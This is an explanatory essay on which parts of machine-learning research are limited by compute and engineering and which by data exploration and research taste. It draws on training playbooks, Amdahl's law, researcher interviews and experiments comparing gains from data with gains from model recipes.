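# Which parts of machine-learning research are limited by compute efficiency and implementation, and which by data exploration and intuition

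## The two kinds of research work, and what makes one a bottleneck

Machine-learning research studies how to build better AI models. A language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers set these numbers in a training run. They feed the model text cut into small pieces called tokens, have it predict each next token, and after every batch adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.

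Engineering optimisation improves a quantity that somebody has already chosen and anyone can measure. An engineer who wants a training run to finish sooner, for example, can time it, change the code and time it again. Exploratory work happens while the goal or the measure is still unsettled. A researcher reads samples of training text, guesses why the model keeps failing at some task or decides what to study next, but has no clear way to measure progress.

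The split matters because AI agents, models that run code and take many steps towards a goal on their own, have become good at programming. Handing coding and tuning to agents should speed up AI progress a great deal if those tasks are the bottleneck, but agents that only code will help much less if the bottleneck is mostly noticing what a model's data lacks or working out what a puzzling result means. Some research time is spent on neither kind of work, since an experiment can take days to run however quickly someone wrote it.

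### One turn of the research cycle

Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their accounts of the job fit a loop in which a hypothesis leads to an experiment, the experiment to a result, and the result to the next hypothesis. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes this loop in unusual detail. It covers how the company, which hosts and trains openly available models, made SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on 11 trillion tokens.

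One turn began with a question about how to lay out the training text. Training sequences have a fixed length and most documents are shorter, so the software packs several unrelated documents into each sequence. By default the model can attend to all the earlier text in the sequence, so it may predict the next line of a Python script with a recipe in its context. The team wanted to know whether preventing attention across documents would change how well the model handled short texts.

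To find out, they ran an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what it contributes. They trained a small stand-in model with about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text, which takes about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The only code change was switching one setting from false to true. They then compared the model's loss curve and its scores on a set of standard test questions with those of the unmodified model. The curves were identical, and so were the scores, apart from a small gain on one test of physical common sense.

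The experiment had shown only that the change did no harm on short sequences, so the team had to judge whether that was enough to adopt it. They adopted it because Meta had reported that it helped when training on long texts, and Hugging Face planned to extend SmolLM3 to sequences of 64,000 tokens, where the change also speeds up training.

That setting was easy to change because the company's training software already supported it. The same team never tested a newer memory-saving design for the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, because nobody had yet built it into the software. So implementation, meaning writing, debugging and running code for an experiment that someone has already specified, can determine which questions researchers ask.

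Research taste is the judgement used at either end of the loop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of that judgement in AI models, defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Taste cannot replace the experiments, though. For example, Hugging Face reports that training on scientific papers can make small models worse because the writing is so specialised and narrow in style, even though a sensible person would expect papers to make excellent training text.

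Results can also be misread, because a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word in an encyclopedia is easier to predict. Losses also aren't comparable when two runs split text into tokens differently. The team therefore looked at test questions as well as the loss curve, and had to use judgment to choose those questions.

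This testing takes a lot of compute. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

### Two numbers that engineers push on

A chip has a peak rate of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP utilisation is the share of that peak which goes into calculations the model needs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) credits the measure to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model. In its simplest form it is

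FLOP utilisation = (tokens per second × 6 × parameters) ÷ (peak FLOP per second)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the 6. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter for each token. Working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

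Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 420 billion operations per token. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 of these chips do about 396,000 trillion operations per second, so they process roughly 940,000 tokens a second and a trillion tokens in a little over 12 days. If an engineering team raises utilisation to 50%, the chips process 25% more tokens a second and finish the same text in just under 10 days.

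However good that team is, it can never exceed 2.5 times its starting speed, because 100% is 2.5 times 40%. In practice it will stop well short, since chips spend part of their time passing data to one another. The *Guide* suggests aiming for more than 40%, and lists PaLM at 46%. Hugging Face's small ablation runs, at 42,000 tokens a second on each chip, reach a little over 30%. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a much larger run, the main training of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. The formula uses the smaller figure for a model of this type. On paper, 21% leaves room for an almost fivefold gain.

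The simple formula ignores the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text. This was about 2% of the total for Beam's main training, but 22% for an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, according to the figures in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026). The ceiling also depends on the chip and the number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits, so if engineers switch to a format with fewer digits but still divide by the old format's peak, the calculated utilisation can exceed 100%, because the new format has a higher ceiling.

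Compute efficiency is a different quantity: how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. Where utilisation is about how many useful operations the chips perform each second, compute efficiency is about how many operations the job needs in the first place. Reflection measured it for every proposed change to Beam's training. The team trained the existing recipe at a series of sizes and fitted a curve to the losses,

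L = aCᵇ + c

where C is the compute in FLOP, c is the loss at which the curve levels off, and b is negative, so that more compute brings the loss down. They then trained the modified recipe and read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match its loss. If the old recipe would have needed 1.2 × 10²¹ operations and the new one got there with 10²¹, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.2. Reflection treated anything within 5% of 1 as noise.

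Utilisation can't exceed 100%, but nobody knows the equivalent limit here, though there must be some minimum amount of computation that can produce a given capability. A 2026 newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Even at the bottom of that range, two years of progress cut the compute fourfold, which is more than the 2.5-fold gain from raising utilisation from 40% to 100%.

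Engineering and exploration both contribute to compute efficiency, so it would be wrong to conclude that only engineering has a ceiling. Plenty of engineering goes into efficiency, such as trying forty learning rates and keeping the best. Epoch AI's figure also includes gains from better training data, some of which began with a person reading documents.

### Whether a result is cheap to score, and whether it needs a new idea

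The division between engineering and exploration conflates two questions. One is whether someone can score the result quickly and with few resources. The other is whether the work needs new ideas or only competent use of old ones. The answers often don't go together, so work that is easy to score may still need new ideas.

| | Known ideas will do | Needs new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to score | Tuning a chip routine | Inventing an optimiser |
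| Costly or hard to score | Making a very large run stable | Deciding what data a model lacks |

Reflection's engineers did a typical piece of chip tuning on Beam. The routine that rescales the numbers passing between the model's layers was occupying so much of each chip that the routines for sending data between chips had to wait. The engineers replaced it with a version from another library, which cut the time for each training step by 10%. The fix took skill and knowledge of the available libraries, but timing the training steps was enough to prove that it worked.

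An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Testing a new one takes fairly little compute, because researchers can train two small models, one with the new rule and one with the old, and compare their losses. But the comparison doesn't show which of the endless possible rules to try next. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer trial before anyone should rely on it.

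Large runs break down often. Beam's main training run used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and had to recover from interruptions 103 times. After a typical restart, it took about an hour to get back near full speed. The engineers retuned the alarms, changed how often the run saved its progress and improved the detection of failing hardware, then relaunched with all these fixes for the last fifth of the training steps. The share of time spent on steps that the finished model kept rose from 73% to 92%. These fixes required no new theory, but the only full test of them is another run of the same size, and this one used about three million chip-hours.

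Deciding what data a model lacks is the hardest of the four to score. The loss is a poor guide, as the Wikipedia example shows, and test questions reveal only the gaps that somebody thought to test for. Hugging Face nonetheless calls data curation, the collecting, filtering and mixing of training text, "by far the most influential aspect" of training language models.

A task can also change from one kind of work to the other partway through. Once a researcher has guessed that a model needs more worked mathematics, adding some and measuring the effect is an ordinary ablation. Reflection used the same compute-efficiency test for changes to its data mixture as for changes to the model's design. The test doesn't cover the initial guess or the choice of which text to measure the loss on.

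Ryan Greenblatt treated the two questions separately when he forecast what agents would soon be able to do, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His boldest predictions, from April 2026, covered software tasks that were "easy-and-cheap-to-verify" and needed few new ideas, the top left of the table. Even "hard to verify" may be too coarse a category. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares using it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them is expensive will probably be automated much sooner than the others. On that view, stabilising a large run is closer to chip tuning than its place in the table suggests, because anyone who can pay for the run gets a clear answer.

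### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the input to research that holds back progress most when there is more of everything else. Computer scientists have a standard way to calculate the effect of one, which Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 for computers with many processors. If a share p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

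Suppose engineering takes 50% of the time in a research project, waiting for runs takes 30%, and thinking takes 20%. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, it takes only 5% of the original project time. The other work still takes 50%, so the whole project takes 55% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast, because the other work would still take just as long.

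In the same calculation, the bottleneck moves from engineering to waiting. After the tenfold speed-up, engineering takes up 9% of the shorter project and waiting takes up 55%. Doubling the speed of the experiment cluster would have made the original project about 1.2 times faster, but it makes the shortened one nearly 1.4 times faster for the same spending on chips.

The calculation understates the value of better thinking, because better judgement mainly reduces the number of experiments a project needs. If thinking counts only as 20% of the hours, improving it can speed up a project by at most a factor of 1.25. But if a researcher chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, the engineering and waiting time both halve, and the project runs 1.7 times as fast even though she thinks no faster than before.

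The shares are also a simplification, because people reallocate their time when some tasks get faster. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same tasks would now take six hours, a gain of 33%, which is the figure from Amdahl's law. But the engineer keeps working eight hours and writes four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so by this measure the gain is 50%. The gain in value lies between the two and depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is proportional to the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 41%.

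The gap widens with larger speed-ups. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, assumes that AI researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer among people he asked. If extra code is worthless without more of everything else, coding ten times faster multiplies research output by 1.8, as in the example above, and no coding speed-up can more than double it. On a common and milder economic assumption, that research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, the same tenfold speed-up multiplies output by about 3.2.

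The higher figure is open to doubt. METR's ordering of the three gains holds only if people judge correctly where AI helps them and spend their time where it is most useful. Some of the new work may be what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them easy. Kwa's examples from his own workplace include building a tool to draw a project's dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Faster coding also can't shorten the wait for a run, unless researchers use the time saved to design experiments that need less computation.

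## What researchers say about where their time goes

The worked example of Amdahl's law assumed that engineering takes half of a project's time. Several groups have asked researchers how they actually work. Owen's eight interviews, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, are a useful baseline because AI then mostly helped by suggesting code, and people still built and ran experiments themselves.

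According to *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the full report on those interviews, three participants worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two came from open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Each talked for an hour, first about their daily work and then about what AI might take over.

All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as slow. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which saves computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones. Another guessed that debugging took 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. Six stressed the importance of planning, since a dull topic weakens the whole project. Owen concluded that planning was vital but quick. However, he inferred this from how people described their projects and couldn't quantify the time, because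 thinking up a hypothesis overlaps with reading papers and designing experiments.

His scheme split data work across three categories. He counted creating a dataset as building a prototype, which he rated easier to automate. He counted improving a dataset as performance engineering, where he was unsure, and looking through examples to form a hypothesis as analysing results, which he rated hard to automate. A researcher who spends a morning reading training text, an hour writing a filter and an afternoon measuring its effect has therefore done work with all three ratings.

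Owen also showed participants two tests, then in development, for AI agents. In one, the agent had to add sparse attention to an existing model, train it further and report the results. In the other, it had to fix a timing bug in code for Nvidia chips. Six of the eight participants thought that agents able to do one or both tasks would automate a substantial share of their work hours, half or more in some cases. One participant pointed out that neither test involved making or curating a dataset, although this takes a good deal of research effort.

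Estimates for the first test varied widely. The participant who had worked on sparse attention said such an agent would automate work that takes up 60% of their time, while another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". By Amdahl's law, the first researcher's projects could run up to 2.5 times as fast. For the second, saving five working days on a three-month project, for example, would speed it up by about 8%.

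### Doubts about faster coding

The participant with the low estimate thought the bug test was too easy because the faulty code produces an error message. Bugs that give wrong results without an error do more harm. This researcher also argued that writing the code is part of the research when nobody has done the experiment before. The person writing it sees every decision the experiment requires, and needs to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. If that's right, some of the hours people report as implementation are also exploratory work, and handing them to an agent saves less time than it seems to.

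Unreliable agents cause a related problem. If an agent tries a new architecture and reports that it failed, the researcher has to find out whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake, which may take as long as doing the experiment.

Another participant saw little effort going into getting AI to "lift the simplest truth out of all of the dirty mess" that data provides, and thought that predicting the next token was a long way from that skill. They thought the same skill would unlock research, mathematics and first-rate software engineering. Agents have since become strong programmers and mathematicians, so the three abilities don't seem to depend on one another as closely as this researcher supposed. But AI companies achieved this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the researcher may still be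 right to doubt next-token prediction alone.

### The 2024 predictions two years later

Owen asked participants for predictions for the five years to 2029. Two expected agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help.

The most optimistic prediction about engineering came true within two years. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help. One of Owen's optimists had also imagined a model managing the next training run. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks.

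These results exceed what the four who expected little full automation had predicted. They don't show whether the two pessimists were right to doubt that agents able to pass Owen's tests would speed up research much. One of the pessimists had estimated that an assistant could add at most 20% to 50%, but had also said that AI that replaces labour instead of assisting it would be a different matter.

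All eight researchers expected AI to take over implementation before it took over forming hypotheses or interpreting results, and so far they have been right. The researchers behind the two unpublished papers rejected the agents' work, partly because its conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Another of their expectations has held up less well. One participant expected that raising a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means the agent could find would be harder to automate than a well-defined task. Such an instruction is open-ended, but the agent can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have since beaten human experts at several tasks of this kind, such as optimising small models of the GPT-2 class.

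### Sorting research tasks by the cost of checking them

In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorted the research done at AI companies along these lines. Writing a fast version of an architecture from a precise specification is easy to check, because the AI agent can compare it at small scale with a slow version that works. Straightforward internal tools are also easy to check. So are some experiments with prompts or with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, if there is a good benchmark that is cheap to run.

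Speeding up a full-scale training run often falls outside this group because a full test is expensive, as it was for the fixes to Beam's run. Some speed-ups also change how the model learns.

Greenblatt was unsure about two kinds of work. One is building environments for reinforcement learning, which are tasks that models practise on, each with a way to score attempts. It isn't easy to tell whether an environment is reasonable, or how much harm results if a large share of them are flawed. The other is collecting and processing data, though he doesn't say why he includes it. Most of the remaining research needs either expensive checks or judgement to find the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result.

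Agents benefit in two ways when their work is quick and easy to check. During training, a company can automatically score huge numbers of attempts, reward the successful ones and use the same score to compare training methods. While working, an agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix what failed and repeat until the budget runs out, so a bad decision wastes some time but seldom ruins the project.

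On some tasks, agents get only the first advantage, extra training, because the company can score the work in training but the agent can't check it on the job. Greenblatt's impression is that agents do far worse on these tasks than on ones they can check themselves, and that performance drops further, but by less, on tasks nobody can easily check. This suggests that being able to keep correcting mistakes helps agents more than the extra training does.

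In his own trials, agents working on large software projects did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On an AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time there on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas and choosing among them. Both kinds of work were easy to check, so the need for ideas probably explains much of the gap, although the research task also started from something that people had already optimised heavily.

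Greenblatt's first guess is that excellent performance on only the tasks that are easy to check would give a moderate speed-up before something else became the bottleneck. As he understands it, much current progress also comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few new ideas. If so, very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up progress a great deal while people supplied the ideas.

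The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can train AI separately on slow parts of research, such as monitoring experiments or spotting anomalies in data, because these produce plenty of examples to learn from. Companies can also record their researchers at the keyboard and train models to imitate them. Researchers would then get results sooner even if no AI could run a whole project. The argument is convincing for monitoring but weaker for data, because finding an odd record is much easier to score than deciding what kind of record is missing.

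### What would hold research back if labour were plentiful

Researchers also complain about resource-intensive checks when they imagine having far more help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent pace, and there would be enough extra to run the copies.

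Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. They also estimated how much faster progress would be, and how much various improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project. They gave their answers about overall progress in years, which the table converts into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No experiment has bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
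|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5–2 times | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 5% faster | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

Even the most optimistic researchers expected 900 times the labour to bring only 20 times the progress. The extra labour includes thinking as well as coding, so on this view both eventually have to wait for experiments. The copies in this scenario have more time to think about each experiment, but they are no more skilled than the people they replace, so the estimates don't show what a researcher with much better taste could do.

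The five researchers disagreed about how much choosing experiments well would help. One said that choosing almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, in which case better choices would help a lot. One also used the word "bug" broadly, to include cases where a researcher is confused about a question, runs an experiment and learns from the results that the question was misguided. Avoiding such mistakes would save a lot, but it takes judgement rather than debugging skill.

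The interviews also help explain how coding can take most of a researcher's time while compute limits the company's progress. Small experiments mostly take coding time, while large ones mostly take compute. Faster coding would allow many more small experiments, but these are useful only if their results carry over to large models. One researcher gave an example of results that might not carry over. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a small trial could have led a company to drop a good idea.

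A later, larger set of interviews also found compute to be the most common worry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, asking how AI might automate AI research and what could get in the way. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit in 11 of them and data in 5. This was mostly data that companies would need to train an AI to do research, so the lower count doesn't mean that data curation matters less.

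Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was validation, because a model can produce many ideas but somebody still has to pick out the few good ones, and experts with decades of experience struggle to do that.

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on how far and how fast the automation of AI research might go. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report three possible bottlenecks from the discussion. The first was compute. The second was messy tasks, which have vague instructions, require a lot of background or lack a clear measure of success. The third was a lack of data on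 real-world work in other fields, which would limit AI's effect on other industries even if AI research itself were fully automated.

Participants also disagreed about whether the list of tasks would stay the same, as Amdahl's law assumes. Under what the workshop report calls the expanding pie model, researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If that happens, a survey of how researchers spend their time today won't show what will limit their progress next.

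### How much weight the testimony can bear

Some of these accounts share sources or authors. Toner and colleagues took one of their two breakdowns of research work from Owen's eight interviews, and Greenblatt co-wrote the workshop report. Forethought found its five interviewees through existing contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly fast progress. Agreement among six of Owen's eight interviewees is also weak evidence that most researchers agree. Even if he had picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of researchers who agree would run from about 35% to 97%.

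In the 2025 interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees in Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) offered several explanations: company researchers have seen models beat expectations first-hand, but people who believe in the technology are also more likely to join those companies, and the companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

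Reports also define research tasks differently. Toner and colleagues count designing experiments as scientists' work and analysing results as engineers' work. Owen includes most of the coding in designing experiments, and lists analysing results among the hardest tasks to automate. Adding up hours under these headings would therefore give a different share for engineering in each report. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a much more detailed list of more than sixty tasks, splitting a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. Its scores for how far AI has automated each task are still the compilers' own guesses.

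Even accurate figures for time spent would not show how much more progress an extra or better hour on a task would bring. Debugging takes a lot of time, yet Forethought's interviewees estimated the gain from eliminating bugs at anywhere from 5% to fivefold. Long hours spent on a dataset might likewise mean that the work is very productive, or only that it is slow.

No one seems to have good measurements of how researchers spend their time. Owen suggested recording their screens. In February 2026 METR was still considering time-use studies. By then many developers were running agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

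People also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had reason to doubt such answers because people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

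Researchers probably know even less about the quality of their intuition. They can check an estimate of how long a task will take by timing it, but they don't find out what a rejected experiment would have shown. The interviewee who thought competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as possible may be right, but had little way of knowing. When the workshop report came out in January 2026, its writers knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn published one that October. It scores the choice of experiments by what happens when they are run.

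## How much past progress came from data and how much from models

Researchers' accounts of how they spend their time are unreliable, but past models offer other evidence about bottlenecks. If better data produced most of the improvement, studying data may matter more than one would guess from the hours people spend on it. Data seems to have contributed a great deal, although much of that gain came from work that needed little intuition.

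### What "algorithmic progress" measures

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. They measure it as the rise in compute efficiency from older models to newer ones, whether or not anyone can identify which change caused it.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens,

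L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

where E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and dataset. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Ho and colleagues then assumed that every parameter and every token counts for more each year, at a steady exponential rate, and looked for the rates that best fitted the record.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. The compute used in actual training runs grew about a million times over the same period, so scale contributed more than efficiency did.

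This method can't separate the effect of better training text from that of a better algorithm, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If a company cleans up its data and its model then reaches the same loss on half as many tokens, the formula treats each token as worth twice as much. A better optimiser that halved the number of tokens would produce the same figure. Epoch AI now prefers to call the whole remainder "software progress".

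The method also assumes that every company's software is equally good in a given year. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can seriously distort the estimate. His first rough correction makes progress nine times slower, with compute needs halving every six years instead of every eight months. Companies do seem to differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes about as much of the efficiency gain in small models to company-specific techniques as to progress shared across the field.

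Other estimates use test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Its main estimate of progress was faster, about sixfold a year. Data can affect test scores more than loss, because a company can train on text that resembles the tests.

### The argument that most of it is data

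Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such rates. Its best guess is that efficiency rises tenfold each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI says the best argument that data explains the gains comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who proposed in 2025 that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately.

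Millidge's main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to training data. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples. Each company had revenue of around $1 billion a year, and he believes most of it came from AI companies.

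Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in people's IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled the tests. He expects that Llama 2 retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. By his count, few recent changes to algorithms had a large effect. The biggest was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on a supply of suitable problems.

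The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, and training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute. The spending figures show how much companies paid for data but not how much the data improved their models, and the same companies spend far more on compute.

Practice questions also can't explain much of the 22,000-fold gain, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text. Epoch AI adds that some estimates try to exclude models trained on generated text and still find very fast progress.

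A further objection is that data and algorithms aren't separate causes. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, so its training data was a product of its algorithm. The same applies to distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model.

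Public records often don't show whether a gain came from data or from models. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum reply from 2026, points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The reply treats this as a gain that needed neither generated text nor paid annotators. But Gopher's dataset had about 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the dataset behind the other two, so DeepMind may have had better methods, better text or both.

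Millidge said his argument rested on experience rather than detailed evidence. He suggested testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute, and said he would bet that the datasets make the bigger difference.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the optimiser and to how models encode word order.

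The datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb starts from crawls of the whole web, and its creators used a classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets, the largest being 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best one. Every run used the same tokenizer and sequence length. They couldn't compare losses fairly across datasets, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

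At the largest budget, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data. But efficiency gains multiply, so counting doublings is more natural. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and models about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the combined gain.

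They also asked whether new recipes work only with new data. They tested all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about a third of the largest budget, and modeled each score as the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect. This model explained 88% of the variation. The remaining 12% includes noise, so they concluded that the gains from recipes and from data are mostly independent.

Judging by their compute figures, the gains overlap more than that. If the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair, efficiency had grown 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. A better recipe may give a small model some of the same benefits as a better dataset.

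The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, ranked well below OpenWebText. Those documents probably do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a programming test might have ranked the two datasets differently.

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that data engineering produced most of the progress and that model research contributed little. They think model research was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can become too slow. A technique that prevents these failures may save no compute in a small run that would have worked without it.

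They also expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, because a large model may be able to learn from almost anything, while a small one has little capacity to waste on junk. Companies now train on far more text than is optimal for their compute, because this gives them smaller models that are cheaper to run. To train on that much text, they would have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset dozens of times.

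The small scale of Patel and Han's experiments is a serious limitation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest training runs, 50 million times Patel and Han's largest budget. Data still matters well above that budget, however. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) cites Nvidia's comparison of datasets for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest budget. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset raised the average score on ten tests by 3 points over one well-known filtered dataset and by 7 over another. In Allen-Zhu's own runs of that size, a promising change to the architecture added 0.8 points on a similar set of tests.

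Model research looks small in the 2019–2025 comparison partly because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. The experiment therefore leaves out the largest known improvement in architecture.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with individual innovations, including the Transformer. They first ran ablations on a tiny 3.6-million-parameter Transformer to measure how much each newer component improved its compute efficiency.

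| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

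Even these modest gains overlap. Multiplying them together with the gain from the Transformer predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that came before it, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern model work better together, so putting back one old part loses more than the new part gained when it was introduced.

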